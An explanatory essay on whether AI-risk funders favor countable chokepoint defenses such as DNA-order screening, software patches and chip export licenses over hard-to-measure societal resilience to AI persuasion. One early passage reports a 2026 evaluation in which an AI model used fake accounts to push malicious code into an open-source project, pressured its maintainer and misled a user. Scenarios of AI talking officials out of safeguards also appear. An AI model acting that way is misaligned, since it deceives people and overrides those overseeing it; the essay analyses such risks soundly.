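# The streetlight effect in AI risk spending: countable chokepoint outputs and unmeasured resilience to persuasion

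## The claim and the terms it uses

The streetlight effect in artificial intelligence (AI) risk spending is an alleged bias in how funders, governments and AI companies choose defenses against catastrophe. The claim is that they favor defenses whose output they can count, such as checks on DNA orders or repairs to software flaws, and neglect a society's ability to withstand persuasion by AI, which has no agreed measure. Skeptics can answer that the countable defenses are a better use of the money anyway, or that something other than counting explains the spending.

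An AI system could do great harm by helping someone build a weapon, by breaking into computers, or by persuading people to act for it. The cause could be a person who misuses the system or a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, groups weapons development, cyber-offense and persuasion under a single heading that covers both causes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, lists similar routes to an AI takeover: hacking, a "super-plague", and making people distrust one another. According to the cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist, he proposes a defense against each and calls the one against distrust "info-defense".

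Many weapons projects and cyberattacks have to pass through a narrow step that somebody can guard. A would-be bioterrorist may need to order synthetic DNA from a company. An intruder often needs a flaw in the target's software, and the vendor can patch it. Training a very large AI system requires advanced chips, and a government can license their export. A control on a step like these is a chokepoint defense.

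Persuasion mostly lacks such a step. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) recounts an incident from July 2026 that illustrates the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It submitted the code from one fake account and endorsed it from another, sent emails pressing the project's maintainer to approve it, and gave false reassurances to a user who asked questions. The attack failed because people were vigilant. The maintainer's approval was a chokepoint of sorts, but it depended on that vigilance, and an AI that fails with one maintainer can try another, or turn to voters, officials or its own developers.

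Protection against that has to be a diffuse defense, spread over a whole population and its institutions. Resilience to persuasion is the name for what such a defense is supposed to produce: a society's capacity to keep forming sound beliefs and decisions, and to recover from errors, while someone is deliberately manipulating it. (The wider phrase "societal resilience" can mislead here. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, use it for any capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks from AI, and they list DNA screening as an example.)

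### The drunkard's search and its neighbors

The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk under a lamppost, looking for a coin dropped a block away. The drunk is searching under the lamppost because there is more light. Versions of the joke go back at least to the 1920s. *Joke* (2013), a post to a linguists' mailing list, describes two early printings that the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole collected. In the October 1932 issue of *Boys' Life* magazine, the searcher is a Mr. Snoop, rather than a drunk, who has lost a five-dollar bill. The drunk and the policeman both appear in Evan Esar's 1945 joke dictionary. In an undated Persian tale, the folk hero Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard.

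The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the story into social science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), calling it "the principle of the drunkard's search". Kaplan thought that behavioral scientists wasted much of their effort this way. The streetlight effect now means searching or acting where information is easiest to get instead of where the answer or the benefit is most likely to be. Economists have also modeled this tendency formally. An ethnographer writing in The New Republic gives the example of researchers who want to know why some children do worse at school than others. They mostly study classrooms instead of homes because children are much easier to study at school, even though many studies show that life outside the classroom matters.

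The classroom data in that example may be excellent data about classrooms, and the streetlight effect would still occur. Goodhart's law differs because it concerns measures that become unreliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the British government set a target of 100,000 tests a day. The target first meant tests carried out, but later it meant maximum testing capacity. When the government announced success, the number of useful tests was far lower than the official figure.

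The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of treating what one has not counted as if it did not matter. Daniel Yankelovich named it in 1971 after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for much of the Vietnam War. In 1962, McNamara was reportedly listing metrics for the war when Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, urged him to add an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara wrote it down in pencil, then erased it and told Lansdale that he could not measure it.

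These problems can easily occur separately in a funder's office. A program officer shows the streetlight effect by paying for DNA screening because the grantee can report numbers to the board, while privately thinking that persuasion is the greater danger. This involves no false belief about the risks. If the officer then concludes that persuasion must be a minor danger because nobody has numbers on it, that is the McNamara fallacy. Goodhart's law applies when the numbers are rewarded. For example, a screening firm paid a fee for every suspicious order would have a reason to flag harmless ones. The remedies also differ, since better incentives might stop the firm's false alarms while the officer's whole budget still went to work that is easy to measure.

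### From orders screened to risk reduced

What exactly can anyone count? DNA screening is a good case to work through. Companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. A screening system compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones, and "know-your-customer" checks establish who is buying. The aim, as Bengio and colleagues put it, is to flag dangerous sequences before anyone can order or produce them. Between the money spent on this and any increase in safety there are four stages:

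| Stage | In DNA screening | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Money, staff, software, a list of dangerous sequences | The company, from its accounts |
| Output | Orders screened, flagged and refused | The company, from its logs |
| Outcome | Fewer attackers obtain the DNA they need | Nobody directly; it consists of events that did not happen |
| Reduced risk | A lower chance of an engineered epidemic, or a smaller one | Nobody directly; analysts have to estimate it |

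The items further down the table are more important but harder to count. Suppose a company screens a million DNA orders in a year and refuses forty. The forty buyers could have been terrorists or vaccine researchers with incomplete paperwork, and a determined attacker might have gone to a different seller the next day. Nobody can tell from the log which of these happened. Estimating how much the refusals reduced risk therefore requires assumptions about how many attackers exist, how many of them need to buy DNA, and what they do after a refusal.

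Defenses against persuasion have the same four stages. A school program on media literacy has a budget, and it has an output that is no harder to count than DNA orders, namely pupils taught. Its intended outcome is that fewer of those pupils fall for manipulation. The risk at the far end also breaks down into parts. Levy and colleagues write risk as the product of three terms:

risk = hazard frequency × probability of harm × impact of harm

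In this setting, the hazard is a decision that could weaken human control over AI, such as whether to merge a piece of code. The probability of harm depends on whether the person discusses the decision with an AI, whether the AI tries to persuade them, and whether it succeeds. Someone could try to estimate the probability of each step.

The usual contrast between "countable" chokepoints and "uncountable" resilience is misleading because it compares an output, such as orders screened, with an outcome. The difference is smaller when outputs are compared with outputs and outcomes with outcomes, since both kinds of defense have outputs that anyone can count and limited evidence on outcomes. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence, in an AI context, for the effectiveness of most of the measures they list, which include DNA screening and media literacy.

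When a company refuses an order for DNA, that company does not ship it, so the output already includes a small physical part of the outcome. A pupil who has sat through a lesson, however, may be exactly as gullible as before. The measurement gap is how much easier it is to measure chokepoint outputs than resilience to persuasion. It comes partly from this real difference and partly from comparing an output with an outcome.

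### The argument in four premises

The allegation of a streetlight effect has these parts:

1. Chokepoint defenses yield countable outputs.
2. Resilience to persuasion has no agreed metric.
3. Decision-makers favor what they can count.
4. The resulting allocation is worse than the one they would choose on all the evidence.

The premise about countable outputs is the least controversial, provided that nobody reads "outputs" as "outcomes".

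The premise that nobody can put a number on resilience could mean three different things. Resilience is unmeasured if nobody has tried to measure it. It is not measured in an agreed way if people have tried with different instruments and have not agreed which one captures it. It is unmeasurable if no observation could add to what we already know about it. Either of the first two could change next year, but unmeasurability would be permanent, and it is very hard to establish. The management consultant Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *How to Measure Anything* (2007), denies that anything is unmeasurable and argues that initial measurements are worth the most because they remove the most uncertainty.

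The argument needs only the claim about agreement, and that is also the claim that the evidence supports. Resilience to AI risks is not unmeasured. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators for a society's vulnerability to such risks, its capacity to cope with them and its capacity to adapt. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts those indicators to judge companies, and warns against letting "societal resilience" become an empty buzzword. A small survey by Levy and colleagues gives a sense of how far apart informed people can be once they do start estimating. They asked eight researchers to rank five scenarios in which an AI persuades someone inside a leading AI company to weaken a safeguard. Nearly every scenario received every rank, from most to least risky. (This was a survey about the danger and not about resilience to it, and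 eight people are very few.)

Persuasion, which has no settled measure, is among the worst-measured AI risks, but even the best-measured ones are not measured very well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the measurement of AI risk in general as short on standardization, repeatability and precision. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, often have weak construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after.

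The claim that decision-makers favor what they can count is about psychology and institutions. In AI policy, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state it most clearly, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They criticize the demand that regulators wait for strong evidence before acting. They argue that some harms are harder to study than others, so a policy that follows the existing evidence will neglect the hard ones. Their example is bias in language models. Openly hostile statements about a demographic group are easy to spot, and developers can train a model not to produce them. The same model may still associate the group with different words and concepts, which is subtler and easier to miss.

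Some figures fit this claim. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of 2,182 AI safety papers published from 2020 to 2025, found that 93.8 percent relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5 percent of AI ethics papers, and that about 1 percent of the safety papers studied people. Levy and colleagues likewise find that safety researchers pay more attention to technical sabotage, such as hidden backdoors in code, than to threats that work through people. These findings show what researchers study, but not why they study it or how a foundation or ministry divides its budget. Since 97.1 percent of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language processing venues, the researchers' training may explain the pattern just as well as a preference for numbers does.

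Spending on resilience could also be low for a reason unrelated to measurement. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience are spread across everyone, so each company or donor has reason to let others pay for it. A company that paid for public education about manipulation would get only a small share of the benefit, so it would hold back even if resilience could be measured perfectly.

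Even if outputs are countable, resilience has no agreed metric, and officials lean toward numbers, it does not follow that they are spending the money badly. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the drunk's coin is under the lamp and a 70 percent chance that it is in the dark. If a search finds a coin that is there nine times in ten under the lamp but only one time in ten in the dark, he has a 27 percent chance of finding it under the lamp and a 7 percent chance of finding it in the dark. He should look under the lamp, because the light makes a search there more effective. If there were only a 1 percent chance that the coin was under the lamp, a search in the dark would be eleven times as likely to succeed.

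Whether the allocation is a mistake therefore depends on how dangerous AI persuasion is and how much protection an extra dollar would buy, and the preference for countable outputs is not evidence about either. The evidence on the danger is mixed. Bengio and colleagues summarize an experiment with nearly 77,000 participants in which conversations with AI models shifted people's stated agreement on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. Levy and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which AI systems persuaded people better than human experts given an incentive to win. Yet as of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory was widespread, or more effective than manipulation by humans. Someone who gives most weight to the experiments will find heavy spending on chokepoints lopsided, while someone who waits for evidence of effects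 outside the laboratory may think it about right.

*In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a physicist's essay on the blog 4 gravitons, argues that working on easy problems can prepare scientists for hard ones. It concedes that scientists sometimes fool themselves into solving an easy problem when they need to solve a hard one. But the spaces they search are too vast to explore at random, and they need new ideas, mathematics or equipment, which easier work can produce, before they can search the harder parts at all. How well this argument carries over to AI risk depends on what the easy work teaches. Better software for comparing DNA sequences will not obviously help anyone measure a public's judgment, so the argument is a better case for funding trial measurements of resilience than for funding another round of screening.

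## What counts of screened orders, patches and chip licenses show

The premise that every chokepoint defense has an output we can count is true, but it matters less than it sounds. The usual figure for DNA screening is the share of suppliers that screen, but the share of orders screened would be more informative. A rising number of software patches can mean two opposite things. We can learn little from the number of chip licenses a government refuses without an estimate of how many chips are smuggled.

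### DNA orders

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers of made-to-order DNA, about 10 percent, have screening that the public can identify. It draws on a world map of these companies kept by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organization in Geneva that promotes screening.

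The true share is probably higher, since a company can screen without advertising it. The share also depends on which companies count as suppliers. The 700 include firms that only resell or distribute DNA, according to *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026). *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the number of companies making gene-length DNA at roughly 200. If all 69 known screeners were among those, the share would be about 35 percent.

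Neither figure measures the share of orders screened. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Large companies presumably fill most orders, so the share of orders screened should be well above the share of suppliers that screen. Each company can calculate its own share from its logs, but combining the logs of 700 competitors is harder.

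The US government will soon have better numbers on DNA screening. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced a 2024 framework that had let suppliers vouch for themselves. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes the new rules. Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who the customer is, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers itself. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five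 years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy leaves out everyone who does not take federal money, a gap that bills in both houses of Congress would close. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that relays coverage in *Science*, describes other reservations. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but objects to the 50-nucleotide cutoff. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the machines laboratories already own and about ways of making a pathogen that do not start with synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get the money for the job. All of these problems could remain even if a supplier complied perfectly and reported excellent numbers.

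Outside the United States the rules are thinner. No binding global standard obliges suppliers to screen, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes. The accounts by Mehta and Hopkins and by Namdeo and Ameneiros give this picture for 2026:

| Place | Rule on screening | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | All sellers and makers would have to screen, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
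| United Kingdom | Guidance on checking sequences and customers | Voluntary |
| New Zealand | A gene technology bill would require screening | Stalled |
| China | No national guidance, though some large suppliers attest that they screen | Voluntary |
| India | No dedicated rules, though it ranks third in number of suppliers | None |

China matters most here, because by IFP's count it has a third of the world's gene-length suppliers, against a quarter in the United States.

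Independent audits have found that screening across much of the industry, including at some companies that claim to do it, is too weak to stop a determined buyer. So a count of companies that say they screen overstates even the output, and it doesn't measure the outcome.

The outcome is hard to observe because IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity policy specialist, told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that nobody wants more empirical evidence of this kind because it would mean there had been an attack. The next best evidence, on failed or foiled attempts, is classified.

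A period without attacks is weak evidence that screening works. Suppose the chance of an attack with synthetic DNA were 2 percent a year and screening halved it to 1 percent. The chance of seeing no attack in twenty years would be about 67 percent without screening and 82 percent with it, so no attack would be the most likely result either way. Analysts can only estimate the benefit with models. IFP cites cost-benefit work by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and gives a return for the UK of £3.50 on every £1 spent on mandatory screening.

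### Software flaws

Software has a better public record. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US civilian networks, keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers have exploited. It added about 245 flaws in 2025, up from fewer than 200 the year before, and the total passed 1,480. Federal agencies have deadlines for fixing the listed flaws. Other organizations are not bound by these deadlines, and many are slow. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations had fully repaired only about 54 percent of the flaws it tracked in "edge" devices, such as the gateways through which employees log in from home, and that the median repair took 32 days.

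An entry in CISA's catalog is much closer to an outcome than a refused DNA order is, because it means that an attacker broke in somewhere and someone else noticed. The reliance on detection is a weakness, since the catalog can grow when attackers do more or when defenders get better at catching them.

The number of patches is even harder to interpret, and AI has made the problem acute. The Paris Peace Forum white paper *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious flaws in widely used software in under a month. Some had gone unnoticed through more than twenty years of human review. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs across critical infrastructure. Discoveries on this scale will raise the patch count, but it is unclear whether a higher count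 means that software is more secure.

A rising count of patches means a safer program if the flaws were there all along. If a program has 200 flaws and searchers who used to find ten a year use an AI model to find 100, and the vendor fixes them all, the count rises tenfold and half the flaws are gone. But if programmers also use AI to ship twice as much code with twice as many flaws, and searchers find the same fraction as before, the count doubles while the program becomes less safe, because twice as many flaws remain.

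To tell these cases apart, one needs to know how many flaws are left, which can be estimated with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams search a program independently. One finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40 of the first team's 100, so it seems to catch about 40 percent of all flaws, and its 80 finds suggest a total of about 200. Together the teams have found 140, which leaves about 60. However, the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two similar AI models will tend to find the same easy ones, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate of what remains will be too low.

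A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the vendor repaired, so the weeks after a patch comes out are dangerous for anyone who hasn't installed it. If a thousand flaws were found in a month and repaired at Verizon's median pace, attackers would have a thousand such opportunities. The time to patch is therefore a more useful measure than the count of patches.

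### Chip licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, rules on each application to export controlled chips, so it can count approvals and denials exactly. Outsiders see much less because US law keeps individual applications confidential.

Even a complete count of chip licenses would mostly reflect the government's own choices. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which had been barred from sale in China, to approved customers there. A decision like that raises the number of licenses granted and lowers the number refused. Its effect on AI risk depends on who gets the chips and what they do with them, and people who agree on the counts still disagree about that effect.

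License counts also leave out smuggled chips, so the same number of refusals can go with very different cuts in supply. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the bureau refused licenses for 200,000 chips in a year, all of which the buyers would otherwise have bought, and smugglers supplied those buyers with 10,000 chips, the controls would have cut their supply by 95 percent. If smugglers supplied 140,000, the cut would be 30 percent, and at the upper end of the range there might be no cut at all.

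Buyers can also rent computing power in another country without any chip crossing a border. So the license count may be the least informative about risk, even though it is the most exact of the counts for these three chokepoints.

### The weakest link

Averages don't reflect an attacker's ability to choose where to attack. Suppose that the suppliers who screen handle 98 percent of all DNA orders and catch 95 percent of the dangerous ones they receive. Screening would then catch a buyer who picked a supplier at random, in proportion to its sales, about 93 percent of the time (0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931), but it would never catch a buyer who sought out a supplier that doesn't screen.

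Real buyers fall somewhere between. Write *q* for the chance that a buyer manages to identify a supplier that does not screen. Then:

chance of catching the buyer = (1 − *q*) × 0.98 × 0.95

With *q* at one half, the chance is about 47 percent. Improving the software so that it catches 99 percent of dangerous orders instead of 95 adds only two percentage points, while halving *q* adds 23. *q* is therefore the most valuable number in the formula, but no supplier can get it from its logs because it describes what an attacker knows.

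The share of orders screened can also overstate how likely the industry is to catch a buyer. If a buyer picks from a list of companies without regard to their size, the chance of reaching one that screens is the share of suppliers that screen. If the 69 known screeners were the only ones among the 700 suppliers, and caught 95 percent of what they saw, they would catch that buyer about 9 percent of the time.

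Zakaria and colleagues conclude, pessimistically, that the least strict supplier sets the level of protection for everyone. IFP disagrees, arguing that screening does at least as much through deterrence and monitoring as by catching buyers at the point of sale. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police trace a stolen car. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, and IFP reports that car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars carried the device.

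The paper uses a model, developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, of a buyer trying to get around screening. The buyer may give up before ordering, or the police may intervene. A buyer who goes ahead succeeds by identifying a supplier that does not screen orders, by choosing one at random, or by using a supplier whose screening fails. A supplier that refuses an order may report the buyer, who tries again if still free and willing. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen orders from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing. The benefit rises quickly once the share passes 50 or 60 percent, and the paper's target for 2030 is 80 percent.

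Reporting and record-keeping can sharply reduce a buyer's chance of success without increasing the number of orders refused. The buyer who picks at random faces a 93 percent chance of refusal on each attempt. If a refusal has no further consequences, ten attempts give that buyer roughly an even chance of success. If each refusal gives the police a 50 percent chance of stopping the buyer for good, the chance of ever succeeding drops to about 13 percent.

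So the defenders are right that one lax supplier need not ruin everything, provided that attackers cannot tell which one it is. Their case has a cost for anyone who likes counting, though. IFP warns against publishing a list of the companies that screen, since it would show attackers whom to avoid. The total can be public, but the details that would let outsiders check it had better not be. The new US policy will strain this, because federally funded laboratories need to know which suppliers have certificates, and what thousands of laboratories know is hardly a secret. (An uncertified supplier may still screen, so some doubt would remain.)

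Cars are stolen every day, so a city can install LoJack transmitters and watch thefts fall. Nobody can run that comparison for DNA screening and engineered epidemics. IFP's curve comes from a model whose authors had to choose its probabilities, and they work for a funder with a large stake in screening. It is still plausible that patchy coverage does almost nothing and that the gains come at high coverage. If so, a program that doubles coverage from 10 to 20 percent can report impressive output while barely reducing the risk.

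Weak spots are much harder to hide in software. An organization that patches 99 percent of its 10,000 computers leaves 100 unpatched, and an intruder can scan for those automatically. Similarly, a buyer of smuggled chips needs to find only one willing reseller.

### What the counts are good for

The defenders have a better reply than LoJack: someone can check their numbers and prove them wrong. Suppliers told the US government that they screened orders, and some of those claims failed when auditors tested them. The count was misleading, but it was a definite claim, and its failure pointed to outside testing as the remedy. The new policy replaces self-certification with testing by NIST, and IFP argues for independent auditors because, it says, the 2024 framework needed them.

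Counting also exposes gaps that nobody would otherwise notice. The figure of 69 in 700 is useful because it is embarrassing. IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on securing DNA synthesis, and none on benchtop machines.

Some tests come close to measuring an outcome. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, examined whether four screening programs, recently updated by their developers to cope with AI, would recognize fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Two did so robustly on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgraded versions of the other two improved. Such tests measure one of the unknowns in the risk, whether a certain kind of attempt would get past the software, although the number of attackers remains as uncertain as before. Sentinel Bio has set a formal goal that by 2030, 90 percent of suppliers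 will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic trials.

Mehta and Hopkins consider tests of this sort very important. They warn that without validated ways to measure what a screening tool can detect, mandates may turn into "compliance exercises without substantive security value". Their own paper shows how easily activity can be counted as progress. It records 18 federal actions on DNA screening since 2022, against three between 2006 and 2018, but the 18 include letters from members of Congress, an announcement and a press release.

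Most of the progress indicators that Zakaria and colleagues propose are also outputs, such as the share of suppliers with a named compliance contact. A few go beyond outputs, including data showing that detection improves over time.

Test results also go out of date. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that technical advances over the previous six months had already forced Sentinel Bio to change its strategy. They concede that screening may one day prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. If attackers' tools improve, 80 percent coverage in 2030 might provide less safety than the same coverage would today, and the count would not reflect the difference.

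GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls mandatory screening one of the best understood biosecurity measures available. That is fair as a description of the procedure, since it is clear what a supplier should do with an order. Screening's effect on the risk of an epidemic is much less well understood, so many supporters treat it as one layer among several. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, want screening to be mandatory but build their strategy on the expectation that prevention will sometimes fail, so they also ask for disease monitoring, faster medical responses and a capacity to recover. Gronvall would like more money to go to vaccines and hospital preparedness.

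These proposals complicate the streetlight argument. Vaccines and hospital beds are also diffuse defenses, yet hospitals and health agencies can easily count them. So if resilience to persuasion is unusually hard to measure, the reason must be something about persuasion, not just that the defense is diffuse.

### Poor evidence on the countable side

The Paris Peace Forum, a nonprofit that brings governments and other organizations together, wrote its white paper with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety center. The paper is the second from the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) project and draws on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries. It describes the evidence on AI-enabled attacks as a fog, even though cybersecurity, with its catalogs and patch times, is supposed to be one of the easier areas to measure.

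The paper makes four complaints about how AI's role in cyberattacks is measured. Tests of what AI models can do rely largely on stylized exercises that the models soon master. No agreed standard defines adequate evidence, so one team's results are hard to compare with another's. Measured ability keeps rising with the computing power the evaluator can afford, so a team with a small budget may mistake the limits of its budget for the limits of the model. Specialists also lack a shared baseline for the most important question, how much AI changes what an attacker can do.

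Even the headline trend has been unstable. In late 2025 government evaluators estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. By early 2026 their estimate was 4.7 months. Over two years, that length would grow to about eight times its starting value at the slower rate and about 34 times at the faster one.

The complaints about evidence come from the white paper and the researchers consulted for it. One researcher in Switzerland said that the field broadly knows what to study but lacks the shared infrastructure to make studies reproducible and comparable. The only funder the paper quotes, an American philanthropist, complained instead that moving from a call for proposals to a payment takes about five months at best. By then, a new model may have made the threat in the proposal out of date.

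Chokepoint defenses are easier to measure than resilience to persuasion, but the difference is one of degree. The white paper's remarks on money also cast some doubt on the idea that funders go wherever counting is easy. Work on AI and cybersecurity offered plenty of flaws to count, yet for years hardly any donors funded it. The white paper finds that philanthropic support for AI safety seldom reaches this work, which it calls a near-empty space between two established fields. It attributes the gap to each field funding its own questions and reviewing proposals by its own standards. In July 2026, however, the Hewlett Foundation pledged $100 million over five years to a program that covers part of that space.

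## Why resilience to persuasion has no agreed measure

Resilience to persuasion is harder to count than hospital beds because it has no agreed definition. Researchers and governments use several overlapping concepts for it, all of which are hard to quantify for the same practical reasons. It is much easier to measure how strongly an AI system persuades, and researchers now do that fairly well, but that doesn't measure how well a society resists persuasion.

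### Three concepts that cover different threats

Epistemic security is the broadest of the concepts. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a society's ability to avert threats to the ways it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. Elizabeth Seger, now at the British think tank Demos, has since shortened this in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026) to a society's "collective ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". The definition covers the whole system, so the closure of a local newspaper can weaken epistemic security even if nobody lies.

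Resilience to disinformation, which is false or manipulated content spread to deceive, is narrower than resilience to persuasion. Even so, BECID's *Mitigating Disinformation Vulnerability* (2023), a literature review from a Baltic research center, finds vulnerability to disinformation hard to define because it has many dimensions and depends on both the person and the circumstances.

Psychological defense is a Swedish concept with its own government agency. *Psychological defence*, a page on Sweden's official emergency information site, Krisinformation.se, defines it as society's collective ability to detect and resist undue information influence that foreign powers direct against Sweden. Influence is "undue" if the people behind it hide who they are or what they want. In *Psychological Defence and Information Influence*, a textbook published by the agency, Falkheimer and Pamment (2025) defend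 restricting the concept to foreign powers because this keeps the state from meddling in domestic debates.

An agency has good reason to limit psychological defense to foreign powers, but that limit makes the concept a poor fit for AI. Suppose a misaligned AI built in Stockholm talked Swedish officials out of a safeguard using only carefully selected true statements. Epistemic security would cover this case, but psychological defense would not, because no foreign power is involved. Resilience to disinformation might not cover it either, because nothing the AI said was false. A country could therefore do well on both narrower concepts and still be vulnerable to this kind of persuasion.

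The broad concept has the opposite problem because it covers almost everything. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) lists seven areas where governments should act: local news, media literacy, proof of where content comes from, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis rules for online platforms, and government planning. Anyone who wanted a single score would have to decide how much weight to give each area, such as local news relative to cybersecurity.

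The score would also need a benchmark. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that a society needs enough epistemic security to handle the crises it faces, and that the level it needs is rising. If so, a society could become less safe even if its score stayed the same.

Seger's project uses scenarios instead of scores. In September 2025, 30 experts mapped four imaginary crises, including a bank collapse and a chemical attack, and looked for the points where intervention would help most. Seger writes that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events resembling the 2024 riots in Britain. That is encouraging, but judging how well the method predicts would also require a list of the scenarios that never happened.

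### The obstacles to measuring it

Anyone who wants to count successful manipulations has to separate them from successful arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that exaggerated a danger to scare someone into a sensible decision would meet DeepMind's definition but probably wouldn't fall under the EU's ban.

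People also disagree about what counts as manipulation even when they share a definition. Akbulut and colleagues defined eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, and asked people to spot them in a small set of difficult examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was −0.046 between experts and laypeople and 0.15 between experts and an AI judge. The AI judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear-cut examples, so the difficulty is in borderline cases, where a skilled manipulator would presumably try to stay.

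A quiz can check whether someone believes a false claim, such as that vaccines contain microchips, but it can't check whether someone holds the correct view on a contested question, because there is no agreed answer. Live facial recognition by British police, one of the topics in DeepMind's experiments, is such a question. True facts can also mislead people. In 2019, WhatsApp rumors that Metro Bank was unstable led customers in Britain to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent. Seger notes that the rumors were believable because the bank's share price really had fallen. A quiz about the share price would not have shown that these customers had been misled, since they would have answered it correctly.

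A democratic government is badly placed to settle such questions. "A Ministry of Truth has no place in a democracy", writes the political scientist Olof Petersson in Falkheimer and Pamment's textbook. Measuring trust instead of accuracy doesn't avoid the difficulty. Bergersen and Lönn (2026), in *Increasing resilience in the age of disinformation*, point out that disinformation often targets trust, but there is no correct amount of trust either. Seger reports that only 43 percent of Britons think their government is trustworthy. This low trust could be a weakness for propagandists to exploit or a fair judgment of the government.

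Successful manipulation often goes unreported. After fraudsters circulated fake videos of trusted figures such as Martin Lewis, a British consumer-finance journalist, one person put £76,000 into an investment fund that did not exist. A victim like that will eventually notice the missing money, but a voter talked into a false belief about immigration has no such loss to notice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people who had just discussed politics with an AI or a human whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). A survey asking citizens how often they are manipulated would therefore mostly measure how suspicious they are.

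There is also no unexposed society to compare with. Before the riots that began in Southport, England, in 2024, officials were slow to release information about a violent attack, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime. Researchers would have to rerun the same summer with a prompt announcement to find out how much the delay mattered. Comparing countries is a weak substitute. Falkheimer and Pamment describe the Nordic region as highly resilient and credit high trust, robust media and low polarization. But the Nordic countries are also rich and speak languages that few foreign propagandists write well, so it's hard to tell which of these differences explains their resilience.

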